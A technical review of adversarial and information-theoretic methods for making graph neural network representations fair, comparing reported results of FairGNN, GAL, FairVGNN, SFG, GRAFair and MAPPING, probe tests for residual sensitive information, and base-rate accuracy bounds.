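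The encoder's reward also keeps growing after the discriminator's cross-entropy passes 0.693, the value for random guessing between two equal groups. Suppose the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 to the wrong group for 90 per cent of people in each group, and to the right group for the rest. Its cross-entropy is 2.08, so the encoder's objective rates this representation far above a fair one. But reversing the discriminator's answers makes them right 90 per cent of the time and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.33. A classifier that used the same information could have a ΔSP of 80 points.

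At equilibrium the discriminator cannot do worse than chance, because the best discriminator would already have reversed its answers. During training this reversal takes time, and in the circling example the discriminator is wrong about everyone for part of each lap. A high discriminator loss is therefore not a sign of fairness. On Pokec-z, a loss well above the chance level of 0.649 means the discriminator is out of date or overconfident.

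Liao and colleagues define leakage in a way that avoids the problem. They take the largest value, over all discriminators f, of

| P(f = 1 | s = 1) − P(f = 1 | s = 0) |

Because of the absolute value, a discriminator that is wrong 90 per cent of the time in each group scores 0.8, the same as one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The cross-entropy loss in the basic version of the method, GAL, lacks this safeguard.

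### FairGNN's covariance penalty

Dai and Wang expected that the game might fail to converge and leave a biased classifier, so FairGNN also penalises the predictions directly:

L_R = | Cov(ŝ, ŷ) | = | E[ (ŝ − E ŝ)(ŷ − E ŷ) ] |

Here ŷ is the predicted probability of the positive label and ŝ is the known or estimated sensitive attribute. The penalty has no trainable weights, so the encoder does not have to adapt to a changing adversary. Because the penalty takes an absolute value, it does not reward the encoder for favouring the other group.

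If ŝ is 0 or 1, the covariance equals π(1 − π) times the difference between the groups' average predictions, where π is the share of people in group 1. On Pokec-z, π(1 − π) is about 0.23. Dai and Wang weight the covariance penalty by 100 when they use a GCN, so a difference of 10 percentage points adds about 2.3 to the objective. A classifier that always predicts one half has a task loss of 0.69, so the penalty is a strong constraint by itself.

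However, the covariance penalty only compares averages. If everyone in group 1 gets a probability of 0.45, while half of group 0 gets 0.9 and the other half gets 0, the covariance is zero but ΔSP is 50 percentage points. Dai and Wang prove that statistical parity implies a zero penalty under the independence condition discussed earlier, but not the reverse. The penalty also does not prevent h from containing information about s.

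In an ablation on Pokec-z, averaged over five runs, removing either the covariance penalty or the discriminator left ΔSP much smaller than a plain graph network's but much larger than the full method's. Each part therefore reduces ΔSP by itself, and the two work better together. The comparison covers only average gaps, so it does not show whether the penalty made training steadier, which was the reason for adding it.

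A second experiment with a graph attention network varied the two weights. As the discriminator's weight rose, ΔSP first fell and then rose again, which Dai and Wang attribute to the difficulty of reaching the global minimum when the discriminator dominates. A larger covariance weight only ever reduced ΔSP, although accuracy fell quickly when either weight was too large. They recommend a discriminator weight between 0.001 and 0.01 and a covariance weight between 5 and 20. Their own main results for this encoder used 0.1 and 2, outside both ranges. (The section on these experiments also swaps the symbols α and β relative to the objective, so anyone copying the values should check which weight is which.)

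### GAL's Wasserstein objective

Liao and colleagues blame the instability on the distance that the discriminator measures. They call their cross-entropy version of GAL the total variation version. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and it can jump when the encoder changes slightly. In the circling example, it stays at 1 as the groups get closer and drops to 0 only when θ = 0.

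The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that one distribution has to move to become the other, which is 2|θ| in the example and shrinks smoothly. It also equals the largest difference in average score that any function f with a slope of at most 1 can produce between the groups. This gives the second version of GAL:

min over encoder and classifier, max over f: Lₜ + λ | average of f(h) in group 0 − average of f(h) in group 1 |

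The discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability. Liao and colleagues limit its slope, though only roughly, by clipping each of its weights to the range from −c to c after every update.

With f(h) = uh, the circling stops. The discriminator's weight grows to the limit c and stays there, while the encoder's updates move θ towards zero from either side, overshooting by at most one step of size 2μλc. Reversing the groups does not help the encoder, because of the absolute value.

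On the Cora citation network, Liao and colleagues found over five runs that the Wasserstein version gave steadier task results and removed more information. They also tested link prediction on two other citation networks, with the document's class as the attribute to hide, using three encoders and three values of λ on each network. The attacker did worse against the Wasserstein version in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but link prediction was also worse in 14. With a GCN on PubMed and λ = 0.95, for example, the attacker's F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.596, while the AUC for links fell from 0.818 to 0.733. Much of the Wasserstein version's apparent advantage may come from its penalty being stronger at the same λ.

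The results also depended on the encoder. On MovieLens with λ = 0.5, the Wasserstein version did better with ChebNet, an encoder that combines information from several links away in one layer. It lowered the attacker's AUC for gender from 0.642 to 0.605 and the rating error from 0.881 to 0.872. With GraphSAGE, which treats a node's own vector separately from its neighbours', it did worse, raising the AUC from 0.680 to 0.715 and the error from 0.866 to 0.893.

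Both versions still require a careful choice of λ. On MovieLens, task results varied more between runs when λ was above 10. On WN18RR, a network of English words, raising λ from 1 to 1.5 in the cross-entropy version increased the attacker's score for predicting part of speech from 0.607 to 0.705.

### FairVGNN's masks and clamped weights

FairVGNN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a generator that hides input columns. The generator learns a probability pⱼ of keeping each column j. In every epoch it draws ten random masks, and the encoder computes h from the columns that remain. Within a mask, the same columns are hidden for all nodes. The sampling uses a smooth approximation so that gradients can reach the probabilities.

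The discriminator is trained as usual. The generator minimises

average of (D(h) − 0.5)² + α × (number of masked columns)

The first term gives discriminator outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 the same loss, 0.16, so the generator gains nothing by making the discriminator confidently wrong instead of confidently right. The second term discourages the generator from hiding columns that the classifier needs. This loss does not prevent vanishing gradients, however, because its gradient is almost zero when the discriminator's output is near 0 or 1, as the last column of the table of gradients shows.

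Wang and colleagues expected some sensitive information to survive because adversarial training is unstable, so they also clamp the first layer of the encoder. Every weight on column j must lie between −εpⱼ and εpⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability that the generator keeps that column. With ε = 0.1, weights can be as large as 0.09 for a column kept 90 per cent of the time and 0.01 for one kept 10 per cent of the time. For a one-layer encoder and normally distributed features, they prove that clamping limits the distance between the groups' average representations.

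The distance between groups does not by itself measure leakage, because halving every weight halves both that distance and the spread within each group. Clamping can reduce leakage because it acts unevenly, limiting the columns that reveal the most.

To test the adversarial training, Wang and colleagues switched off the clamping and then left either the discriminator or the generator untrained. Average bias over five runs rose in both cases, usually more when the discriminator was untrained. This fits the earlier point that a weak discriminator gives useless gradients. When only the generator was untrained, the encoder could still learn to reveal less about the sensitive attribute.

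They also removed the masks, the clamping, or both. These are the ΔSP values in points for a GCN, with the spread over five runs:

| Graph | Full FairVGNN | No masks | No clamping | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.77 ± 0.39 | 5.56 ± 3.89 | 3.19 ± 3.51 | 7.74 ± 5.05 |
| Credit | 5.02 ± 5.22 | 6.94 ± 2.86 | 9.05 ± 4.55 | 11.91 ± 2.34 |
| Bail | 6.53 ± 0.67 | 7.24 ± 0.26 | 6.61 ± 0.48 | 8.32 ± 0.60 |

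Across three graphs and three encoders, clamping lowered the average ΔSP in eight of nine settings but reduced the spread between runs in only six, so the evidence that it improves fairness is stronger than the evidence that it improves stability.

The results on the German credit dataset should be read with caution, because FairVGNN may have been approving nearly every client when it used GIN, an encoder that adds up the neighbours' vectors. It had an accuracy of 70.2, an F1 score of 82.4 and a ΔSP of 0.43. If 70 per cent of the clients in a test set are good risks, a model that approves everyone has an accuracy of 70.0 and an F1 score of 82.4.

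### SFG's bound on the Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can scale a change in its input. For a matrix, this is the largest singular value, so a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 0.5 has a constant of 3. If an encoder's constant is K, a mask that shifts the input by a distance r shifts h by at most Kr. A small K therefore keeps h fairly steady as the masks change at random, and the discriminator has to adapt to smaller changes.

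The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* introduces NIFTY, which normalises each layer's weights by their Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues tried this kind of normalisation in place of clamping. It gave a larger ΔSP than clamping on German (3.74 against 1.36, with GraphSAGE) and Bail (7.53 against 6.53, with a GCN), but a smaller one on Credit (2.60).

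The product of the layers' constants can be much too high. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 3. The product of their constants is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 1.5. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, therefore bound the layers jointly in a method called SFG (Stable Fair GNN):

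‖ M₁ M₂ ⋯ M_L ‖ ≤ K

M_l is the weight matrix of layer l, including a graph-dependent term, and the bars stand for the largest singular value of the whole product.

This constraint is hard to handle for all the weights at once, but it is convex in any one layer's matrix while the others stay fixed. SFG therefore updates one block of weights at a time. It takes a gradient step and, if the new weights break the bound, replaces them with the nearest weights that satisfy it. For a single layer with a bound of 1, a matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.5 would become one with singular values of 1 and 0.5.

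SFG also changes the task loss. According to the slides for *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, some nodes become overfitted as the model pursues fairness, and this destabilises training. For each masked copy of the data, SFG replaces the average loss with

η + C √( average of [max(ℓ − η, 0)]² )

where ℓ is a node's loss, η a threshold and C a constant. Nodes with a loss below η contribute nothing to the average, so the model stops fitting them more closely.

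Chen and colleagues report that, on three real-world graphs, SFG was stable and beat other adversarial methods in both accuracy and fairness. An encoder can satisfy the bound just by shrinking h, so the bound alone does not remove sensitive information. Any gain in fairness has to come from the discriminator working better under the bound.

### GRAFair's information bottleneck

*Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* blames two faults of adversarial training, vanishing gradients and two networks that converge at different speeds. Its method, GRAFair, has no discriminator. The objective uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. With G for the graph and its features, GRAFair minimises

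I(s; h) + I(G; h | s, y) − α I(y; h | s)

The first term is the information that h contains about the sensitive attribute, and the second is the information relevant to neither s nor y. The last is the information about the label beyond what s already reveals, which h should keep. Since h depends on s and y only through the graph, the sum simplifies to

I(G; h) − κ I(y; h | s), with κ = 1 + α

(The paper writes β for κ.) Neither term can be computed exactly, so GRAFair minimises an approximation based on bounds for both:

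average over nodes of [ KL( N(m, v²) ‖ N(0, 1) ) − κ log p(y | h, s) ]

For each coordinate of h, the encoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation v, and draws the coordinate from the normal distribution with those parameters. The first term adds a penalty of ½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²) per coordinate. This penalty is zero only if the encoder gives every node the standard normal distribution, so the term penalizes all the information the encoder puts into h.

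During training, the classifier receives the group attribute s along with the encoder's output h. The label loss then no longer rewards the encoder for separating the groups, because the classifier gains nothing if h also encodes s, and the adversarial loss penalizes the encoder for encoding it. After training, other classifiers can use h without s.

The information about s in h cannot exceed the average of the first term, so in principle that term limits leakage, but the experiments used κ between 100 and 1,000, which lets the encoder store a great deal of information if it helps predict the label. An ablation with a GCN removed each mechanism separately, and which one mattered more depended on the graph. Without s as an input to the classifier, ΔSP rose from 1.18 to 13.12 on Bail but only from 0.81 to 1.83 on German. Without the first term, it rose to 5.29 on Bail and 8.93 on German.

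The paper's evidence that rival methods are unstable is the spread of their results over five runs. These are its ΔSP figures with a GCN, except for FairGT, which is a graph transformer. Graphair uses a discriminator to learn an altered version of the graph.

| Method | Discriminator | Bail | Credit | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | No | 8.54 ± 0.75 | 7.49 ± 5.66 | 43.18 ± 4.36 |
| FairGNN | Yes | 6.51 ± 0.77 | 13.50 ± 5.01 | 38.33 ± 5.02 |
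| FairVGNN | Yes | 6.15 ± 0.47 | 2.27 ± 2.48 | 1.44 ± 2.57 |
| Graphair | Yes | 5.59 ± 0.85 | 12.08 ± 9.54 | 6.45 ± 0.26 |
| NIFTY | No | 4.19 ± 0.70 | 9.76 ± 0.14 | 3.46 ± 1.73 |
| FairGT | No | 5.34 ± 0.32 | 3.13 ± 11.42 | 3.19 ± 4.71 |
| GRAFair | No | 1.18 ± 0.27 | 1.18 ± 0.81 | 0.81 ± 0.47 |

The adversarial methods vary a lot on Credit, but so does the plain GCN, and FairGT varies most, so the table does not show that discriminators cause the variance. GRAFair does not always have the lowest variance, contrary to the paper's claim, since NIFTY varied less on Credit and Graphair varied less on German. Tuning may also have contributed to the differences in variance, because the paper lists a single configuration for FairGNN but a search over several settings for GRAFair.

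Some of GRAFair's steadiness may also come from predicting the same label for almost everybody. Its F1 score on German was 80.95 in all five runs, which is what a model scores by labelling every node positive when 68 per cent of the test nodes are positive. On Credit with GraphSAGE, adding random noise to the features changed no predictions. The Bail results are more convincing because the model clearly separates the two classes there, with an F1 score of 92.10 against 77.50 for the plain GCN.

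### The remedies on a pre-trained encoder

FairGNN, GAL, FairVGNN and GRAFair trained their encoders from scratch. SFG was designed for models like FairVGNN, which learn the masks and the encoder together. Of the methods discussed so far, only FairMigration trained a pre-trained encoder against a discriminator. Its results can't show whether its remedy for the inverted-attribute problem works, because of the error in its printed adversarial loss.

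Some of these methods are easier than others to apply to a pre-trained encoder. The covariance penalty and the Wasserstein objective need only the predictions or h, so they can be added to fine-tuning without changing the encoder. Clamping would immediately alter the pre-trained weights. With ε = 0.01, the smallest value Wang and colleagues searched, no first-layer weight could exceed 0.01. GRAFair needs an encoder that outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the first term of its loss would pull every pre-trained vector towards the same distribution.

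Fine-tuning also adds a problem that training from scratch does not have. The encoder is already useful at the start, but the discriminator's weights are random, so its first gradients would disturb the encoder without making it fairer. A sensible precaution, which none of these papers tests, would be to train the discriminator on the frozen encoder before letting its gradient reach the encoder.

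## Sensitive information that remains after training

If the discriminator is only guessing when training ends, the theory supports concluding that h no longer contains the sensitive attribute only when that discriminator is the best possible one. A real discriminator can fall short of this in two ways.

A real discriminator has limited capacity. The linear discriminator in the earlier example outputs one half for everyone, although checking whether h is zero would identify every person's group.

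The discriminator also trains against an encoder that keeps changing. Suppose the encoder's output h has two coordinates, and the current discriminator predicts group 1 when their sum is high. The encoder can defeat it by giving everyone in group 1 the vector (1, −1) and everyone in group 0 the vector (−1, 1). Both sums are zero, so the discriminator is at chance, although either coordinate alone reveals the group. With more training the discriminator would learn this pattern, but the encoder changes in the meantime.

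### The probe test

A proper test starts once the encoder is finished, so the probes have a fixed target:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute h for every node.
2. Divide the nodes that played no part in training the encoder into three sets, for training the probes, tuning them and scoring them.
3. Train several probes from scratch, including at least one linear model and a few nonlinear ones.
4. Report the strongest probe's score, next to the score for guessing and the score on an encoder trained without a discriminator.

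Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, test encoders in a similar way. They set aside a tenth of their data for the probes, which are a logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees, and neural networks with zero, one and two hidden layers. They measure leakage as the highest AUC among the probes.

AUC suits this test better than plain accuracy, which a probe can raise by always predicting the larger group. The test is also less precise on small graphs. With 100 test players from the NBA graph, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is about five points, so 55 per cent can't be distinguished from chance.

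Linked nodes share much of their input, which also complicates probing on graphs. If friends are divided between the probe's training and test sets, a flexible probe can match a test user to a similar training user, who probably lives in the same region. This is a realistic attack on a network where some people disclose their region, but the probe's accuracy may overstate what the encoder would reveal about strangers on a new graph.

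A successful probe proves that h leaks. A failed one proves only that this probe found nothing, and a stronger one might still succeed.

### Tweets

The clearest early demonstration that sensitive information can remain after adversarial training comes from text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets per dataset to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained a discriminator, connected by gradient reversal, to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author. The race labels were estimated from location and dialect. Groups and labels were balanced, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

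During training, the discriminator's accuracy soon fell to about 50 per cent and stayed there. After 50 epochs of training to predict sentiment, with race as the attribute, it was 49.0 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets. It identified race 56.0 per cent of the time. An attacker reached 59.7 per cent on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed.

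Attackers trained on nine tenths of the encoder's training tweets and tested on the rest reached 58 to 64 per cent accuracy, depending on the task and attribute. The encoder had therefore not simply overfitted to those tweets, since the information could still be recovered from the data on which the discriminator had seemed to fail.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the discriminator. The standard one had 300 hidden units, and they tried up to 8,000, as well as several discriminators at once with different starting weights. These are the attacker's accuracies, in per cent:

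| Task and attribute | No discriminator | One, 300 units | One, 8,000 units | Five, 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 55.7 |

Five discriminators left less sensitive information than one did on all three attributes, but lowered task accuracy by one to two and a half points. A larger discriminator removed more information about gender but not about race, and the largest left slightly more information about age than training without one. With ten discriminators, the network did not learn the task at all. The same happened on the sentiment task when the discriminator's weight was raised to 5, which left accuracy at 50 per cent.

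The results were worse when Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment, which resembles a difference in base rates. The attacker then reached 73.5 per cent without a discriminator and 60.6 per cent with the standard one. Larger discriminators all left more leakage than the standard one, between 63.8 and 69.4 per cent. Using five discriminators reduced leakage to 58.6 per cent, but using two raised it to 70.8, so adding discriminators does not reliably help.

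They also tested a warm-up like the one suggested above for fine-tuning, training the discriminator for some epochs before its gradient reached the encoder. It did not improve on the other methods. But their encoder was not pre-trained, so the experiment does not show whether a warm-up would protect useful features.

### Chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. The task was to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) or an enlarged heart, and the sensitive attribute was the patient's recorded sex. The encoder was a standard image network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, so this setup is closer to fine-tuning than the tweet experiments are.

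Adversarial training removed little of the encoder's information about sex. After ordinary training, the strongest probe recovered sex with an AUC of 0.978 on both tasks. With a discriminator, the AUC was still 0.950 for oedema and 0.947 for an enlarged heart. A version whose discriminator also took the diagnosis into account did no better. Parikh and colleagues tried eight weights for the discriminator, with five random seeds, and probes could recover sex throughout. They leave open why adversarial training fails to remove this information here but succeeds on other data.

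A wider comparison on oedema covered 51 configurations of many methods, and only 16 met a criterion close to chance. One of the 16 gave every patient the same output, and six released a single score instead of a representation. Three more lowered the AUC for the diagnosis from 0.84 to about 0.75. Another three added random noise to each vector and failed once the test averaged out the noise or allowed repeated releases. The remaining three included one of three attempts with several discriminators, which passed on the test set but not on the development set. These results come from one training seed, and Parikh and colleagues present them as exploratory, so they are better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how the methods rank.

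The same comparison shows why one linear probe, such as a logistic regression, is not enough to test for remaining sensitive information. LEACE edits finished vectors to remove the information a linear classifier could use. Parikh and colleagues applied it after expanding the vectors with random nonlinear features. Linear probes then did about as well as guessing, but the strongest nonlinear probe still reached an AUC between 0.83 and 0.91.

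Neither study used graphs. The argument about capacity and moving targets does not depend on the type of data, but the amount of leakage clearly does. Training against the discriminator removed more than half of the above-chance leakage of race in the sentiment task, but almost none of the above-chance leakage of sex in X-rays.

### Inference from a node's own vector or a neighbour's

The most direct evidence on graphs comes from GAL. Liao and colleagues trained attackers on the encoder's output and tested them on held-out nodes. Their best trade-off on MovieLens, described earlier, used ChebNet and the Wasserstein version of GAL. The attacker still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.605, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Each user's input in this graph is only an identity number, so the encoder must have learned about gender from the ratings.

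Bringing the attacker's score closer to 0.5 increased the rating error. With a heavier penalty, the same encoder lowered the score to 0.526, but its rating error rose to 1.258, almost 50% higher than without a penalty. GraphSAGE did better, lowering the score to 0.516 with a rating error of 0.970, compared with 0.849 without a penalty.

On the CiteSeer citation network, link prediction fell to chance with every encoder at the largest penalty. Even then, with a GCN and the cross-entropy loss, the attacker recovered the sensitive attribute, the documents' classes, with an F1 of 0.652. The attacker was a message-passing layer, so it could combine the vectors of linked documents.

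Message passing can also expose sensitive information in a way that does not arise with tabular data. A node's vector contains information about its neighbours, so an attacker can guess a node's attribute from a neighbour's vector alone. On MovieLens, a user's neighbours are films, and a film's vector contains information about the people who rated it. Liao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, attackers could infer users' attributes from film vectors at well above chance.

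Their defence trains the discriminator to predict a node's attribute from the vector of a neighbour, or of a node n links away, instead of from the node's own vector. As the penalty grew, attackers did worse with both the node's own vector and the neighbour's. Small penalties mainly protected the neighbours' vectors and left the node's own vector more exposed, so a system that releases both would need both kinds of training. Task performance fell less when the discriminator used more distant nodes, because their vectors contain less information about the target.

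Liao and colleagues also prove a guarantee against every possible attacker. If H is the uncertainty about s that remains once h is known, in bits, any attacker is wrong with probability at least

H / ( 2 log₂(6/H) )

The theorem's guarantee is weak. With two equal groups and no leakage, H is 1 and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent. Applying the formula also requires knowing H, which a researcher can only estimate with probes or a similar model, so the theorem can't replace the test.

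All but one of the GAL benchmarks involve link prediction, and the remaining one involves predicting a property of molecules, so they do not show how much of a sensitive attribute remains in an encoder fine-tuned for node classification.

### Cleaning the graph before training

*MAPPING* (Song and Palanisamy, 2024) uses the discriminator at an earlier stage, to clean the features and links. This is done once, and anyone can then train any graph network on the result. The method combines the discriminator with distance covariance, a measure of dependence that needs no training.

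The squared distance covariance uses two distances for every pair of people, one between their feature vectors and one between their sensitive attributes. It is the average product of these distances after both sets have been centred. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent. Ordinary covariance can be zero even when they are dependent, as in the example with group 1 at zero and group 0 at −1 and 1, where the squared distance covariance is 0.125. Song and Palanisamy add distance covariance partly to steady the adversarial training, as Dai and Wang did with their covariance penalty.

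The method works in four steps:

1. Mask the sensitive columns, any column whose distance correlation with s is above a threshold such as 0.7, and columns that are strongly related to s but contribute little to predicting the label.
2. Learn a weight for each remaining column. The loss keeps the weighted features close to the originals, while penalising their distance covariance with s and rewarding a discriminator's errors.
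3. Learn a weight for each link by training a GCN on the task, with a penalty on the distance covariance between the predictions and s.
4. Delete the links with low weights.

With a GCN trained on the cleaned data, ΔSP fell from 9.28 to 2.81 on Bail, from 9.00 to 1.39 on Credit and from 31.42 to 4.54 on German. Accuracy rose by about a point on Bail and half a point on Credit, and fell by about a point on German. Without the second step, ΔSP on German was 16.82, but that step includes both the distance covariance and the discriminator, so the discriminator's contribution is unknown.

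Song and Palanisamy tested leakage on the cleaned features and links, not on h. Their attacker also has the labels and knows the sensitive attribute of between 0.3 and 20 per cent of people, and trains a one-layer GCN to infer the rest. They report that the cleaning limits this attack on German even when the attacker knows many attributes. Testing the inputs is useful because an encoder can't extract information about s that they do not contain. But the attacker is a single small network, and a deeper encoder could recover information it missed. In the later *Taipan*, Song and Palanisamy (2026) still infer several sensitive attributes at once from graphs whose owners have removed them.

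### Why a small gap can hide strong leakage

If h contains no information about s, ΔSP is zero, but ΔSP can be zero even if it does. Suppose the first coordinate of h measures payment habits, which have the same distribution in both age groups, and the second is the customer's age group. A classifier that gives the second coordinate a weight of zero has a ΔSP of zero, but a probe can still identify every customer's group from h.

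In the X-ray experiments, most of the information about sex in the ordinarily trained encoder for oedema did not reach the prediction. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest probe separated the sexes with an AUC of 0.978, but the AUC was only 0.613 when the probes received just the classifier's final score. The gap in positive predictions was 6.9 points for the encoder trained with a discriminator and 14.7 for the ordinary one, though these two figures may come from different mixes of patients. Both encoders revealed sex almost perfectly, so the smaller gap did not come from removing sex from h.

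Parikh and colleagues also saw fairness gaps fall, sometimes to zero, because the diagnoses themselves became less accurate.

A probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on how large the gap could become. With groups of equal size, a probe with accuracy a would have a gap of 2a − 1, the limit given earlier, if it were used as the classifier. So 56 per cent accuracy means that some classifier on h has a gap of at least 12 points, although the current one may have none.

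That matters when someone reuses the encoder, which is the usual reason for pre-training one. Suppose a second team takes the frozen vectors from the example and trains a classifier for a new label, which is positive for 70 per cent of older customers and 30 per cent of younger ones. If payment habits do not help predict this label, age group is the only useful coordinate. The most accurate classifier then predicts the positive label for every older customer and no younger one. It is right 70 per cent of the time, but its ΔSP is 100 points, while the base rates differ by only 40. The second team could not have foreseen this from the first team's fairness report.

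Releasing the vectors also exposes people directly, since anyone who has them can run the probe. If a bank keeps h to itself and uses it for one classifier, the gaps in that classifier's predictions matter more than the leakage. Measurements of those gaps are valid only until the bank retrains the classifier or fine-tunes the encoder on new labels, because either change can make predictions depend on a direction that the old classifier ignored.

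## How differences between groups limit accuracy

If adversarial training worked perfectly, h would be independent of s, and every classifier on h would have a ΔSP of zero. If the groups' base rates differ, such a classifier has to make mistakes, however good the data and the encoder are.

### The base-rate bound

Write b₀ and b₁ for the two base rates, and e₀ and e₁ for the classifier's error rates in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate r, then

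e₀ + e₁ ≥ | b₀ − b₁ |

The proof is a matter of counting. If 30 people out of 100 are truly positive and the classifier labels 40 as positive, at least 10 of those predictions are wrong. The same reasoning covers a classifier that labels too few people positive. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between r and its base rate:

e₀ ≥ | r − b₀ | and e₁ ≥ | r − b₁ |

Wherever r lies, its distances to b₀ and b₁ add up to at least the distance between b₀ and b₁, which proves the bound.

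With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.2. If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is the average of the two, so it is at least 0.1 and accuracy can't exceed 90 per cent. Better information does not raise this limit. The four classifiers below all have access to the true labels of 100 people in group 0 (base rate 0.3) and 100 in group 1 (base rate 0.5). The last three give both groups the same number of positive predictions and otherwise make as few mistakes as possible. The gaps are in percentage points.

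| Positive predictions, group 0 and group 1 | Mistakes, group 0 and group 1 | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 50 | 0 and 0 | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 | 0 and 20 | 90% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 and 40 | 10 and 10 | 90% | 0 | 20 | 14.3 |
| 50 and 50 | 20 and 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 28.6 |

In the third row, ten people in group 0 wrongly get a positive prediction, and ten in group 1 wrongly get a negative one. To hide group membership this way, the encoder has to use information about it.

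At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference, which is 10 per cent here. Zhao and Gordon also warn that overall accuracy can hide these errors. If group 1 were a tenth of the population, a classifier could make all its errors in that group and be 98 per cent accurate overall, while being wrong about one in five of the group's members.

If ΔSP is small but not zero, the same argument gives e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − ΔSP. In the example, a ΔSP of 5 percentage points raises the upper bound on accuracy from 90 to 92.5 per cent.

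The bound limits the best achievable accuracy, but it does not predict how much accuracy a real classifier will lose when it is made fair. A classifier that is right 70 per cent of the time in each of two groups already has error rates summing to 0.6. A base-rate difference of 0.2 only requires them to sum to at least 0.2, so it does not by itself force any further loss.

### GAL's bound for an encoder that leaks

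Liao and colleagues extended the result to graph encoders that still reveal something about s. Let A be leakage as they define it, the largest difference that any discriminator can produce between the groups' rates of positive answers. Theorem 1 of their paper on GAL is

e₀ + e₁ ≥ | b₀ − b₁ | − C·W ≥ | b₀ − b₁ | − 2RC·A

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations, R is the maximum length of h, and C is the classifier's maximum slope. The errors are cross-entropies, which are never smaller than the classifier's average error.

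The first step holds because moving a representation by a distance d changes the classifier's output by at most Cd. The groups' average outputs therefore differ by at most C·W, so C·W can replace ΔSP in the earlier bound. The second step holds because turning one group's distribution into the other's means moving a share A of it, and no part has to move further than 2R.

With a base-rate difference of 0.2 and 2RC = 1, the errors must sum to at least 0.2 when nothing leaks, 0.15 when A is 0.05, and 0.1 when A is 0.1. From A = 0.2 upwards, the theorem no longer limits accuracy. With a steeper classifier, it stops limiting accuracy at a smaller A, such as A = 0.05 when 2RC = 4.

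For a binary classifier, ΔSP can't exceed A, so the errors sum to at least |b₀ − b₁| − A. This bound is at least as strong as the one with 2RC unless the classifier gives everyone the same answer.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on A for a given accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time in each group and the base rates are 0.3 and 0.5. The base rates differ by 0.2 and the two error rates sum to 0.1, so A must be at least 0.1. If the groups are the same size, some discriminator could then identify the group at least 55 per cent of the time. In the extreme case, where the label and the sensitive attribute coincide, Zhao and colleagues point out that no deterministic encoder can keep the label and remove the attribute.

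### Equal prediction rates and equal error rates

The usual discriminator receives only h, so at equilibrium it enforces marginal invariance and therefore statistical parity. Dai and colleagues also classify adversarial methods for node classification under statistical parity. The discriminator does not constrain how errors are distributed within each group. In the table, the perfect classifier has a ΔSP of 20 points and a ΔEO of zero, while the parity classifier with 40 positive predictions per group has a ΔSP of zero and a ΔEO of 20 points.

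When two groups have different base rates, no useful classifier can satisfy both parity and equalized odds. A group's rate of positive predictions is b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate), where b is its base rate. If the groups have the same true and false positive rates, as equalized odds requires, their rates of positive predictions can be equal only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The classifier would then approve deserving and undeserving people equally often, which makes it useless. Parity and equal opportunity can hold together, as in the last row of the table, but group 0 then has many more false positives.

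Zhao and Gordon show that a fair representation helps to bring the groups' overall error rates together if the best rule for predicting the label is nearly the same in both groups. This weaker criterion, accuracy parity, does not rule out the perfect classifier, but it does not guarantee equal opportunity either. In the third row, both groups have an error rate of 10 per cent, yet ΔEO is 20 percentage points.

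### A discriminator that also receives the label

A class-conditional discriminator, D(h, y), predicts s from the representation and the true label. The game then splits into two, one over nodes with positive labels and one over nodes with negative labels. The equilibrium argument applies to each, so the encoder's best response is to give both groups the same distribution of h within each label. A classifier that receives only h then has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups, which is equalized odds.

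When the discriminator receives the label y as well as the encoder's representation h, a difference in base rates changes its chance level, because y alone helps predict the group s. With equal-sized groups and base rates of 0.3 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, a discriminator that ignores h can guess group 1 for every positive node and group 0 for every negative one, and be right 60 per cent of the time. Its best cross-entropy is 0.672 instead of 0.693. The encoder can't reduce this advantage and gets no gradient from it.

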